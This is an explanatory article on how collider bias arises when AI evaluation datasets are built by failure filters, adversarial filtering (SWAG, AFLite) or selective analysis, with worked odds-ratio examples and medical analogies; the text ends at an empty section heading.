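# Collider Bias from Filtering and Selection in AI Evaluation Datasets

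## What collider bias is and where evaluation data are selected

Collider bias is a statistical error in which two properties seem related because someone has selected the data by something that both properties affect. It is best known from epidemiology, where researchers often have to study whoever turns up in a hospital or stays in a trial. It can also arise when developers test AI systems. They measure a model on an evaluation dataset, which is a collection of items such as questions, images, tasks or prompts. Many of these datasets contain only items that earlier models got wrong, others contain only attacks that worked, and some analyses include only correct answers. Any of these selection rules can make unrelated properties correlated in the remaining data.

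### Causal graphs and colliders

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct effect as an arrow from the cause to the variable it affects. The arrows never form a loop, because a variable cannot cause itself, and the graph has to include every common cause of any two variables in it. Leaving out an arrow from one variable to another assumes that the first has no direct effect on the second.

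*A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives the example of smoking, matches and lung cancer. Smoking makes people more likely to carry matches and to get lung cancer, so it is a common cause, with arrows running from it to both. People who carry matches get lung cancer more often, although matches don't cause it, and the association disappears if one looks only at non-smokers.

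A chain differs from a collider. Suppose a gene variant raises the risk of heart disease, and doctors prescribe a diuretic to heart patients. The arrows run from gene to disease to drug, so carriers take the drug more often than other people. Among heart patients, knowing who carries the variant doesn't help predict who takes the drug, because the prescription depends only on the diagnosis.

If smoking is added as another cause of heart disease, arrows from the gene variant and from smoking both point to the disease. This makes the disease a collider, a variable with two or more causes in a causal graph. The variant and smoking are unrelated in the whole population, since neither causes the other and they share no cause, but they are related among heart patients. A patient without the variant must have become ill for some other reason, and smoking is one of the more likely reasons, so smokers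 are more common among the patients who lack the variant. If the variant and smoking were the only causes of the disease, every patient without the variant would be a smoker. Restricting the data therefore removes the association that a common cause or a chain produces, but creates an association between the causes of a collider.

Hernán and colleagues add two points that matter for filtered datasets. First, restricting the data to people who take the diuretic also links the gene variant with smoking, because taking the drug is an effect of the disease. Second, a larger sample reduces chance associations but not those created by how the data were selected.

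Collider bias can also arise when the causes are already correlated. Downey (2022), in *Jumping to Conclusions*, used the college-entrance scores of about 1,400 young Americans, whose maths and verbal results correlated at 0.73. Among the 95 whose two scores added up to at least 1,320, the correlation was −0.33, because a student with a modest verbal score needed a high maths score to reach that total.

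Collider bias is an association between causes of a collider, or between variables linked to those causes, that appears because a researcher restricted the data to certain values of the collider or adjusted for it statistically. Doing either with one of the collider's effects can also produce this bias.

### Two medical examples

The classic case is from *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946). Some doctors at the time were removing gallbladders to treat diabetes, and the paper showed that hospital records could make diabetes and gallbladder disease look connected when they were not. Downey gives a simplified version. In a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have an inflamed gallbladder, independently of each other. Each disease gives a person a separate 5% chance of entering the hospital sample, so someone with both has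 two chances, and someone with neither has a 1% chance. In the population, 3% of both diabetics and non-diabetics have an inflamed gallbladder, but in the sample 5.7% of diabetics and 13.4% of other patients do.

Real hospital data have also shown the effect, but in the other direction. The online notes *Collider bias* (2026) describe a 1979 analysis by David Sackett, in which locomotor disease and respiratory disease had an odds ratio of 4.06 among 257 hospitalized people and 1.06 among 2,783 people from the general population. (The odds ratio measures the association between two yes-or-no properties and equals 1 when they are unrelated.) Selection can thus create a positive or negative association between two diseases, depending on how they combine to bring people into hospital.

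The birth-weight paradox shows how misleading such an association can be. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* describes Jacob Yerushalmy's finding that low-birth-weight babies of smokers died less often than those of non-smokers. Among all babies, those of smokers died more often. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an explanation from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that treats birth weight as a collider. A small baby whose mother smoked is probably small because of the smoking. If the mother did not smoke, the baby is small for another reason, perhaps malnutrition or a birth defect, and some of those reasons are much more dangerous. There are other explanations, including one that counts all fetuses still at risk instead of only babies already born, but this one shows that smoking could look protective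 among small babies even if it protected none of them.

### How an evaluation dataset is made

A team building an evaluation dataset first collects a candidate pool, which is the full set of items before any filtering. Each item has an answer key, or a grading rule if no single answer is right. The team may then run one or more existing models, called filter models, on the pool and use their right and wrong answers to decide which items to keep. The items it keeps are the retained set. Other developers later run new models on the retained set, a grader compares each response with the key, and the developers report a score, often the share of items answered correctly.

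Suppose a pool has 10,000 questions. One in five needs a long calculation, one in five needs an obscure fact, and the two properties are independent, so 400 questions need both. A filter model fails every question that needs either and answers the rest correctly. The team keeps only the 3,600 questions the model failed. Among these, every question that doesn't need a long calculation needs an obscure fact.

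A new model answers correctly all of the plain questions, 90% of those that need only a long calculation, 50% of those that need only an obscure fact, and 45% of those that need both. Long calculations make questions harder for this model. Across the whole pool, it scores 81% on questions with long calculations and 90% on questions without them. On the retained set, it still scores 81% on questions with long calculations, but only 50% on the others. Someone who sees only the retained set could conclude that the model does better when a question needs a long calculation. This is the same error as in the birth-weight paradox, with obscure facts in place of birth defects.

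Real filters are less clean than this one. The size of the false association depends on how much each property changes an item's chance of passing the filter.

### Where the selection happens

Selection can enter at three points: when builders keep items, when testers record attacks or failures, and when analysts choose which responses to study.

The invented team used a failure filter, which keeps an item only if one or more filter models get it wrong. In adversarial filtering, a related method, builders repeatedly remove or replace the items that a trained classifier predicts correctly. Whether a filter model fails an item depends on many of the item's properties, including its topic, length, wording and answer-key quality. Failure is therefore a collider, and keeping only the failed items selects on it, just as studying only hospital patients selects on hospital admission.

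Selection can also happen when data are recorded, before anyone decides which records to keep. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, and if they save only their successful attempts, nobody can later compare those with the failed ones. Death certificates similarly cover only people who have died. According to *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death*, this can strengthen or even reverse an association between two conditions, because death is a common effect of both. Price and Wharton (2024) give a simpler example in *Bell Correlations as Selection Artefacts*, a paper on quantum physics. A traveller and Death each choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and the traveller dies if both choose the same city. Anyone who interviews only the survivors will think that travellers can predict where Death is going.

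A researcher who keeps every item and every response can still introduce collider bias by analysing only some of them, such as the correct answers or the answers that changed when the prompt did. *Exploring causality from observational data* describes how epidemiologists make the corresponding distinction between selection into a study and selection into the analysed sample, where the usual example is people dropping out before the study ends. Sometimes the research question itself contains the restriction. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* gives the example of asking whether gallbladder inflammation worsens diabetes "among hospitalized patients". Asking how topic relates to answer length "among failed items" restricts the sample in the same way.

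Random assignment does not protect against this kind of late selection. Hernán and colleagues describe a trial of an HIV drug that, by assumption, has no effect on whether patients develop AIDS. Some patients drop out because of the drug's side effects or because they are severely ill. The treated patients who stay therefore tend to be less ill than the untreated patients who stay, so the drug looks protective. A researcher who randomly assigns two prompts to items and then studies only the correct answers has the same problem.

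Selection before random assignment is less worrying. According to the same paper, volunteer bias cannot arise if researchers randomize people only after they have agreed to take part. Similarly, if a researcher randomly assigns prompts to items in a finished retained set and keeps every response in the analysis, the prompts can be compared fairly on those items. The result may not hold for the candidate pool.

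### Three things that are not collider bias

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes two meanings of "selection bias". Traditionally, the term referred to a sample that does not represent the population, so results from it may not generalize. In causal inference, it means the more specific problem of conditioning on a collider. A retained set can be unrepresentative without any collider bias. For example, a random tenth of the questions in American medical licensing exams may be a poor guide to how a model would serve patients in Kenya, but the random draw has not linked any two properties of the questions.

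Unrepresentative results may still be correct for the data they came from. But Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, point out that an estimate with collider bias describes no causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced it. The association itself is real. In the invented retained set of 3,600 questions, all those without long calculations do need obscure facts. But the association is not causal, because removing the calculation from a question would not make it need an obscure fact. Price and Wharton make the same point about their travellers, since a survivor who had gone to the other city would have met Death there.

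Regression to the mean is the tendency of results chosen for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. Unlike collider bias, it needs only one noisy measurement and no second property. For example, a model that has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly will miss about 100 of them in one run. If its developers rerun it on only those 100, it will get about 50 right without having improved. A failure filter can produce both problems, since it picks items partly for their properties and partly because of the filter model's random errors.

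Enrichment means that some kind of item makes up a larger share of the retained set than of the pool. In the invented example, questions that need an obscure fact make up 20% of the pool and 56% of the retained set. Items with a wrong answer key can be enriched in the same way, because a filter model that answers them correctly is counted as having failed. The same filter often also causes collider bias, which concerns the relation between two properties. Enrichment of one kind of item does not by itself show that two properties have become associated.

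### "Selection collider bias" in language models

Hernán and colleagues credit Judea Pearl, as well as Peter Spirtes and colleagues, with first describing this bias in causal graphs. In 2022, Emily McMilin, an independent researcher, applied this description to the text used to train language models.

A person's sex at birth does not depend on the year, so knowing that a random person was born in 1801 does not help in guessing their sex. If that person has a Wikipedia page, however, "male" is the better guess, because fewer women of that time had the resources and recognition that lead to a biography. In McMilin's graph, date and gender both affect access to resources, which makes access a collider, and access in turn affects who gets into Wikipedia.

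McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, looked for the resulting association in BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in missing words. One test sentence, for example, stated that someone was a teenager in 1953, with the pronoun left blank. For dates from 1801 to 2011, the models gave more weight to female pronouns as the year increased, with a correlation above 0.75. McMilin also tested the names of Reddit forums. The association between forum and gender was five to ten times weaker in BERT, which, unlike RoBERTa, was not trained on web pages shared by Reddit users. This fits the selection bias hypothesis, but RoBERTa had other extra training data as well, and McMilin called for more robust tests.

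A follow-up, *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022), introduced the term "selection collider bias" for cases where the way a dataset was gathered creates a collider relationship that would not otherwise be in it. McMilin distinguished this from ordinary sample selection bias, which need not involve two causes. The date experiment gave similar results with more sentences, and the association was not obviously stronger or weaker in larger models. The graph came from background knowledge about Wikipedia and Reddit, and the experiments do not rule out other explanations. For example, a model could learn much the same pattern from older prose that uses "he" for people in general.

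## How large a false association a filter creates

For two yes-or-no properties, the size of the false association depends on how likely the filter is to keep an item with both properties, only the first, only the second, or neither. These four probabilities are enough to calculate how much the filter changes the odds ratio.

### An example with wrong keys

In an invented example, a pool has 10,000 items, of which 20% are hard and 5% have a wrong answer key. The two properties are independent, so wrong keys are as common among hard items as among the others. A filter model fails 10% of the items with neither property, 60% of those that are only hard, 90% of those with only a wrong key, and 95% of those with both. A filter that keeps only the items this model fails would keep 2,355 of them.

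| Kind of item | Items in the pool | Failure rate | Items in the retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | 7,600 | 10% | 760 |
| Hard, correct key | 1,900 | 60% | 1,140 |
| Not hard, wrong key | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Hard, wrong key | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| All | 10,000 | 23.55% | 2,355 |

The question writers made mistakes at the same rate in hard and easier items, but in the retained set, 95 of the 1,235 hard items (7.7%) and 360 of the 1,120 easier ones (32%) have a wrong key. The model usually gets an easier item right, so when it fails one, a wrong key is a likely reason. Someone who audited only the retained set would find wrong keys about four times as often among the easier items, and might conclude that the question writers had taken more care over the hard ones.

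Wrong keys also became more common overall, rising from 5% of the pool to 19% of the retained set. This enrichment affected hard items too, though much less than the others.

### Deriving the formula

The odds of a wrong key are the number of items with a wrong key divided by the number without one. The odds ratio is the odds of a wrong key among hard items divided by the same odds among the rest. In terms of the four groups, this equals (both × neither) / (hard only × wrong key only). In the pool, it is (100 × 7,600) / (1,900 × 400) = 1.

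Let p be the selection probability of each group. The first digit after it is 1 for hard items and 0 for others, and the second is 1 for items with a wrong key and 0 for others. The filter multiplies the size of each group by its own p, so the odds ratio in the retained set has the same four counts as before, each with a p attached. Separating the two gives:

**odds ratio in the retained set = odds ratio in the pool × (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01)**

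In the example, the second part is (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.90), or about 0.18. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn call this part the bias factor in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (2018). Epidemiologists have long known the formula, and *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives a short proof.

The bias factor does not depend on how common the properties are in the pool. If only 1% of the keys were wrong, the odds ratio would still fall to 0.18, but the percentages would be closer together, with wrong keys in 1.6% of the retained hard items and 8.3% of the other retained items.

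The formula also works when the properties are already related in the pool. Suppose hard items in the pool were more likely to have wrong keys, with an odds ratio of 2. The odds ratio in the retained set would be 0.35, so hard items would appear less likely to have wrong keys. The odds ratio in the pool would have to exceed 5.7 for the retained set to show a positive association.

The formula also explains why hospital data can be biased in either direction. In the simplified diabetes example, the factor is 0.39. Nguyen and colleagues used another case from Berkson's paper. In that case, the chance of entering the sample is 0.93% for people with both diseases, 0.56% for diabetes alone, 0.45% for gallbladder disease alone and 0.41% for neither. Having both diseases raises the chance of admission by more than the two separate effects multiplied together, and the odds ratio in the hospital is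 1.5.

### When there is no bias

The bias factor is 1 when p11 × p00 equals p10 × p01. This happens when the selection probability is a product of one term for each property. Suppose a filter keeps the items a model fails. The model fails 10% of plain items, being hard doubles that rate, and a wrong key triples it. If the model fails 60% of the items with both properties, the factor is (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.3) = 1. Both properties affect selection and become more common in the retained set, but they remain unrelated there. A collider in a causal graph therefore means that bias is possible, and the selection probabilities determine whether there is any.

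In the simplest case, a filter responds to only one of the two properties and leaves the odds ratio between them unchanged. Jiang and Ding use this case to justify a standard rule for studies that compare sick people with healthy ones. If researchers choose the healthy participants without regard to exposure, the odds ratio is unaffected, even though they recruit a far larger share of the sick. Two separate checks also leave the odds ratio unchanged if one depends only on difficulty, the other only on the key, and each item has to pass both independently.

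A failure filter can rarely meet this condition when both properties greatly raise the failure rate. In the main example, being hard multiplies the failure rate by six and a wrong key multiplies it by nine. To avoid bias, the model would have to fail items with both properties at 54 times the base rate of 10%, or 540% of the time. Even if it failed all of them, the factor would only rise to 0.185. The bias here comes mainly from the other three failure rates, especially the low rate on items with neither property.

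Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the role of that base rate with a party of 100 guests. Half ate tainted food and ten had the flu, independently of each other. If each always causes a fever and nothing else does, the odds ratio between the two causes among feverish guests is 0, because every feverish guest who avoided the food must have had the flu. If 20% of guests with neither cause also develop a fever, the odds ratio is 0.2. Similarly, the more often a filter model fails items for unrelated reasons, the weaker the false association between the recorded reasons.

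Effects that add up can also create a false association. Suppose a model fails 10% of plain items, being hard adds 20 percentage points, and a wrong key adds 30. The model then fails 30% of items that are only hard, 40% of items that only have a wrong key, and 60% of items with both. Keeping only the failed items multiplies the odds ratio between hardness and a wrong key by (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.5. Jiang and Ding prove that when two properties push selection in the same direction and their effects add up, the odds ratio after selection is never higher than the true one. They prove the same for effects that add up on the log-odds scale, as a logistic regression without an interaction term assumes.

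This lets us reason about the direction of the bias without knowing the four probabilities. Jiang and Ding apply it to a study of sudden infant death syndrome, in which the odds ratio between the syndrome and the mother's use of antibiotics during pregnancy was 1.42. If antibiotic use and the infant's death each made a family more likely to enter the study, and the combination had no extra effect, then the true odds ratio is at least 1.42. The selected data alone cannot confirm these two assumptions.

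### A check on real data

The log odds ratio shifts by the log of the bias factor, which is −1.74 in the main example. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, describe this shift as the interaction term in a model of the log selection probability. They show that this term also equals the bias in regressions with a count outcome. For a continuous outcome with normal errors, the bias is the interaction term times the error variance.

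One test of this effect used data from a British study that has followed families since the early 1990s. A mother's education does not influence whether she has a son or a daughter, and in the full cohort the two were unrelated. By age 20, only 22% of the sons and 36% of the daughters returned a questionnaire. Among those who did, each step up in the mother's qualifications seemed to raise the odds that the child was a son by about 12%.

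The researchers could see who had dropped out, so they could estimate the interaction directly. It was 0.133 for education, and the observed bias in the regression coefficient was 0.134. For smoking before pregnancy they were −0.238 and −0.203, and for body mass index 0.002 and 0.003. A logistic model of participation with no interaction term was much less informative, because nearly all the mothers' traits predicted participation but the clear biases were in education and smoking. This matters for reweighting because researchers often base their weights on such a model.

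The exact result applies to odds ratios. Gkatzionis and colleagues find that filtering can change a ratio of two percentages even when the interaction is zero, if the properties are already associated in the pool.

### The sign of the bias

Nguyen and colleagues derive the bias without assuming anything about how the two causes combine. For causes that are independent in the pool, its sign is that of p11 × p00 − p10 × p01, whichever measure of association one uses. They also give the size of the gap in percentages. In the wrong-key example it works out as

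**gap = w × (1 − w) × (p11 × p00 − p10 × p01) / (share of hard items kept × share of other items kept)**

where w is the share of wrong keys in the pool. The filter keeps 61.75% of the hard items and 14% of the others, so the gap is 0.05 × 0.95 × (−0.445) / (0.6175 × 0.14), or −24.5 percentage points. That is the difference between 7.7% and 32%.

Some of their conditions depend only on the direction of each effect. If both properties make failure more likely, whether or not the other is present, the bias is negative among the failures, the successes, or both. If one property makes failure more likely and the other less likely, the bias is positive in at least one group. Suppose the wording of some questions gives away the answer. The model fails 40% of ordinary questions, 10% of giveaway questions, and 90% of questions with a wrong key, whether or not the wording gives away the answer. The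 factor for a failure filter is (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 4. Giveaway questions and wrong keys are now positively associated in the retained set, because the model seldom fails a giveaway question unless its key is wrong.

A wrong answer key usually makes the model more likely to fail, but on hard questions it can have the opposite effect. If a hard question has a well-known trap, the person who wrote the key and the model may make the same mistake, and the model's wrong answer is then marked correct. Suppose the model fails only 40% of hard items with a wrong key, and the other rates are as in the main example. The odds ratio between difficulty and a wrong key is then 0.07 among the failures and 13.5 among the successes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that whenever the direction of one property's effect depends on the other property, the bias is negative in one of these groups and positive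 in the other.

### Other filters on the same pool

The size of the false association can depend heavily on the rule for keeping items. The table below shows the results of several rules applied to the same 10,000 items, with a second filter model that has the same failure rates as the first. The two models' failures are independent given whether an item is hard and whether its key is wrong.

| Items kept | Number | Wrong keys among hard items | Wrong keys among others | Odds ratio |
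|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 2,355 | 7.7% | 32% | 0.18 |
| Both models fail | 1,174 | 12% | 81% | 0.03 |
| At least one of two fails | 3,536 | 5.9% | 22% | 0.23 |
| One model succeeds | 7,645 | 0.65% | 0.58% | 1.13 |

If the two models fail independently, requiring both to fail squares every selection probability and therefore the bias factor. Four in five of the retained items that aren't hard then have a wrong key, even though a team might have added the second model to make sure its items were difficult. Independence is an extreme assumption, because real models share some of their weaknesses. If the second model failed exactly the same items as the first, adding it would change nothing.

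Keeping items that at least one model fails is a looser rule than keeping those that a single chosen model fails, and it produces slightly less bias. Gkatzionis and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations that kept between 10% and 90% of the cases. With the effects on selection held fixed, keeping a smaller share produced more bias. A smaller share does not always mean more bias, since a randomly chosen tenth of the pool has none.

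Keeping only successes leaves the two properties almost unrelated. To succeed, the model has to avoid every cause of failure. If the causes act independently, the chance of avoiding them all is a product with one term per cause, which is the condition for no bias. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, a paper from 1993, show that in this arrangement, called "noisy-OR", the causes are negatively related when the effect occurs and unrelated when it does not. In the main example, causes acting independently would make the model fail 95.6% of the items with both properties. It actually fails 95%, so the odds ratio among the successes is 1.13 instead of 1.

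That small difference shows how easily the result for successes can change. The odds ratio among successes would be 0.23 if the model failed 99% of the items with both properties, and 2.25 if it failed 90%. Among failures, the odds ratio would only change from 0.18 to 0.17. An analyst who knows the failure rates roughly can therefore predict the effect of a failure filter here, but not whether the successes will show a positive or a negative association.

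Every dataset also leaves some causes of failure unrecorded. The formula remains correct, because each p is an average over everything else that varies between items, but the averaging can reverse the sign of the association. Druzdzel and Henrion give an example with two causes and an unobserved third. When the third cause is present, the effect occurs with probability 0.99 if both other causes are present, 0.8 if only one is and 0.6 if neither is. When it is absent, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.2 and 0. The association is negative in both cases. If the third cause is present half the time, the averages are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.3, and the factor is (0.99 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.19, so the association is positive. In an evaluation dataset, the third cause might be the topic. A filter could then make two properties negatively related within every topic but positively related in the dataset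 as a whole. This cannot happen with noisy-OR causes, whose association among failures stays negative however the unrecorded cause varies.

### Selection on a noisy sign of failure

Filters often act on an imperfect sign of failure, such as a grader's verdict or users' reports that an item was difficult. Selection then depends on an effect of the collider, and the bias is usually weaker. If the grader in the main example misjudges 10% of failures and 10% of successes, the odds ratio in the retained set is 0.33 instead of 0.18. If both error rates are 30%, the odds ratio is 0.65.

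Correct responses that the grader marks as failures weaken the bias, because they let items into the retained set for reasons unrelated to difficulty or to the key. Missed failures do not have this effect. If the grader's only error were to miss a random tenth of the failures, all four selection probabilities would shrink by the same proportion and the odds ratio would stay at 0.18.

Chaudhuri and Richardson (2012), in *Using the structure of d-connecting paths as a qualitative measure*, prove that when a researcher adjusts for an effect of a collider, the association between the collider's causes is weaker the further down the causal chain that effect lies. The proof applies to jointly normal variables in simple causal graphs.

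With yes-or-no variables, noise can reverse the sign of the bias as well as weaken it, and Nguyen and colleagues work out when this happens. Suppose a model fails 10% of items with neither of two properties, 30% of items with one and 70% of items with both. Among the items marked as failures, the odds ratio between the properties is 0.78 with a perfect grader and 1.12 with a grader that gets one verdict in five wrong. The noisy set mixes real failures with mislabelled successes, and the association depends on both. This reversal cannot happen in the wrong-key example, where the bias stays negative as long as the grader is right more often than not.

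### Properties that vary by degree

Many properties of an item, such as its length or the number of reasoning steps it needs, vary by degree. If a filter keeps only items whose sum on two unrelated traits exceeds a minimum, the traits become negatively correlated among the items kept. Cook (2017) simulated two independent traits, each distributed like IQ scores, in *Negative correlation introduced by success* and found that the correlation became more negative as the required total rose.

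When a filter keeps only cases where the sum of two independent normal traits with equal variance is high, the traits become negatively correlated among the selected cases. The sum is independent of the difference between the traits, so the filter reduces the variance of the sum but not of the difference. If it removes a fraction k of the sum's variance, the resulting correlation is −k / (2 − k).

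The value of k depends only on how strict the selection is. *Response to genomic selection*, a paper on animal breeding, gives the formula k = i × (i − x), where x is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean and i is the average score of the selected group in the same units. For the top half, x is 0, i is 0.80 and k is 0.64, which gives a correlation of −0.47. The correlation is −0.62 for the top 23.55%, the share that the failure filter kept in the main example, and −0.71 for the top tenth. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* describes a simulation in which a university admits 200 of 1,000 applicants on the sum of a test score and a school grade. The two correlate at −0.71 among those admitted. The formula gives −0.64 for that share, and a gap of this size can easily arise by chance in a sample of 200.

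Filtering can remove or reverse a positive correlation in the pool, as with the college-entrance scores. If two normal traits correlate at 0.5, the correlation is close to zero in the top half by total score and about −0.33 in the top tenth. *Correcting for selection bias after conditioning on a sum score* describes the same problem in psychiatry, where researchers may study only patients with at least a certain number of symptoms. If a patient's other symptoms leave them one short of the cut-off, they must have the remaining symptom to be included.

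*A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* distinguishes two effects of selection that could be confused in such results. Selection on a sum of grades and test scores can change a correlation even if the selected group covers every possible test score, because an applicant with a very low score can still get in with excellent grades. A narrow range of scores among the selected cases makes a real correlation harder to find.

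In real filters, the sum also includes luck, since a model may fail an easy item or guess the answer to a difficult one. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) gives exact results for systems of normal variables after this kind of cut-off, and the same method covers the case with luck. If luck accounts for half the variance of the total, the correlation in the top tenth is −0.26, compared with −0.71 without luck.

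## Filters that remove items a classifier finds easy

People who write test questions often leave clues to the answers. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The second sentence alone should not give the answer away, but *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) reports that a language model trained only on second sentences was right 72% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Researchers call such clues annotation artifacts, and adversarial filtering is meant to remove them.

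### Replacing easy wrong answers

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method to build a test of common sense. Each of the 113,000 questions describes a moment in a video and gives the start of the next sentence, and a model picks one of four endings. The right ending usually comes from the video's real caption. For the wrong ones, the team had a language model write 1,023 endings per question. A filter then cut these to nine:

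1. Split the questions at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In each test question, find wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one, and swap two of them for unused endings that it rates higher.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

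The classifier combined four models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then read five of the nine remaining endings for each question, and the team dropped any that the workers called gibberish or liked best.

### Removing whole items

SWAG's builders could generate as many wrong answers as they needed. AFLite, a later method, removes whole items, so it works on any dataset that already has labels. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues used it to build WinoGrande, a set of common-sense questions with one-word answers, and Le Bras and colleagues then studied it in detail. It has five steps:

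1. Turn each item into a list of numbers that represents its features. For SNLI, the team trained RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data, used its internal values to represent the other items, and threw that 10% away.
2. Split the items at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part to predict the label from the numbers, and test it on the other part. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its tests in which the classifiers got its label right.
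4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
5. Go back to step 2 with the items that remain. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

For example, if an item is in the test part 20 times and the classifiers predict its label correctly 18 times, its score is 0.9. The average score over all items is the classifiers' accuracy on items they were not trained on. Ideally, the filter would find the subset with the lowest such accuracy, but there are too many subsets to search. AFLite instead removes the items with the highest scores, then recalculates the scores because each removal changes what the classifiers can learn from the remaining items.

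### What the filter selects on

Whether an item survives depends on its features, its label and the classifier, which depends on the other items in the dataset. For example, the word "nobody" is a strong sign of a contradiction in SNLI, so a pair with this word is easy if its label is "contradiction" and hard if it has any other label. Survival is therefore a collider, because the features and the label both affect it.

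Dataset builders introduce this selection bias on purpose, to cancel an association between the features and the label that already exists in the pool. If the odds ratio between a word and a label is 4 in the pool, the filter needs a bias factor of 1/4 to bring it to 1. A weaker filter leaves some of the association, and a stronger one reverses it.

Suppose 1,000 sentence pairs contain a certain word, and 700 of them are contradictions. A classifier that relies on this word labels all 1,000 pairs as contradictions. If the dataset's builders removed every pair it got right, only the 300 other pairs would remain, and the word would perfectly predict that a pair is not a contradiction. If they instead removed 50 correctly classified pairs at a time and retrained the classifier after each removal, 300 pairs of each kind would remain after eight rounds. The word would then no longer help the classifier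 predict whether a pair is a contradiction.

Real items have many features, and a filter that removes one word's correlation with the label may reverse another's. It can also create correlations between features that were unrelated in the pool. For example, the filter is more likely to keep a contradiction that contains "nobody" if something else in the pair suggests a different label, so the two opposing clues will tend to occur together in the retained set.

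### Evidence that filtering removes clues

Le Bras and colleagues tested AFLite on artificial data where they knew what the clues were. They arranged points of two classes in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate. They then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class, and gave the rest random noise. These clues let a linear classifier succeed. AFLite removed most of the clues' effect. The linear classifier failed again, but a more flexible model could still separate the circles.

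RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6% after filtering. The smaller training set explains little of this, since the model still scored 88.3% on the original test when trained on a random subset of the same size. The fall is weak evidence that the filter specifically removed artifacts, because removing the items a model finds easy will lower its score whatever made them easy. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed some genuinely easy items.

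A more direct check is a model's accuracy when it sees only the second sentence, which fell from 72.0% to 48.5% after filtering. This is still well above the one-third expected from random guessing, so either some clues survived or the filtered set had an uneven mix of labels.

If the removed items were teaching models false clues, models trained on the remaining items should do better on tests from other sources. The team compared RoBERTa models trained on all 550,000 SNLI items, on 182,000 items chosen by AFLite, and on 182,000 chosen at random. This table gives some of their accuracies on outside tests:

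| Outside test | All items | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, shared word sequences | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, shared phrases | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress test, noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

The large gains are on HANS, which contains pairs of sentences that look alike although the second doesn't follow from the first. One would expect this if AFLite had removed items that taught the model to rely on overlapping words. But the researchers scored only pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow, so a model that gave that answer more often would also have done better. The filtered and full datasets gave similar results on the other tests, though the filtered data gave slightly worse results on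 two that are missing from the table.

The benefit was smaller for images. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, down to 40% of its size. A model trained on the filtered set scored 10.4% on a difficult outside test, compared with 8.5% for a model trained on a random 40% of the data and 20.6% for one trained on all of it. The filter tended to remove typical views of an object and keep unusual ones, such as the cocoon of a monarch butterfly. A test set made of the images it kept may be a useful challenge, but accuracy on it is a poor estimate of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

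### How selection creates a clue

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) showed in *Competency Problems* how selection can introduce clues into a dataset. They assume that no single word should predict the label in a test of language understanding. "Amazing" can appear in a negative film review, for instance after "not" or as sarcasm.

Suppose someone thinks of reviews in which the word is equally common with both labels. Whenever a review contains "amazing" and is negative, the writer rejects it with probability r and thinks of another. Out of every 200 reviews with the word, the writer keeps all 100 positive ones and 100 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is therefore

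**100 / (100 + 100 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)**

If the writer rejects nothing, 50% of the accepted reviews containing the word are positive. This rises to 67% if the writer rejects half of the negative reviews with the word, and to 91% if the writer rejects 90% of them. Gardner and colleagues call this process rejection sampling. Acceptance is a collider, and the bias factor is 1 / (1 − r), where r is the fraction of negative reviews with the word that the writer rejects.

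Collecting more reviews in the same way does not reduce the bias. If r is 0.1, the expected share is 52.6%. Among 100 reviews with the word, chance moves the share by about 5 percentage points, which easily hides the bias. Among 10,000, chance moves it by only half a point, so the bias becomes obvious. Gardner and colleagues used this comparison with chance to test for artifacts in SNLI and found far more than earlier work had. Many were ordinary words, such as "for" and "there", with only a slight link to a label.

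Models had learned these weak clues too. The researchers gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, with no other text. For the words most strongly linked to a label, the model gave that label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability, on average, than for the words least linked to it. They note that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

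Their assumption is stricter than some uses require. Real reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, and a company that only wants to sort reviews should let its model use this association. The association is an artifact only if the test is meant to measure whether the model understands the whole text.

### Filtering as a remedy

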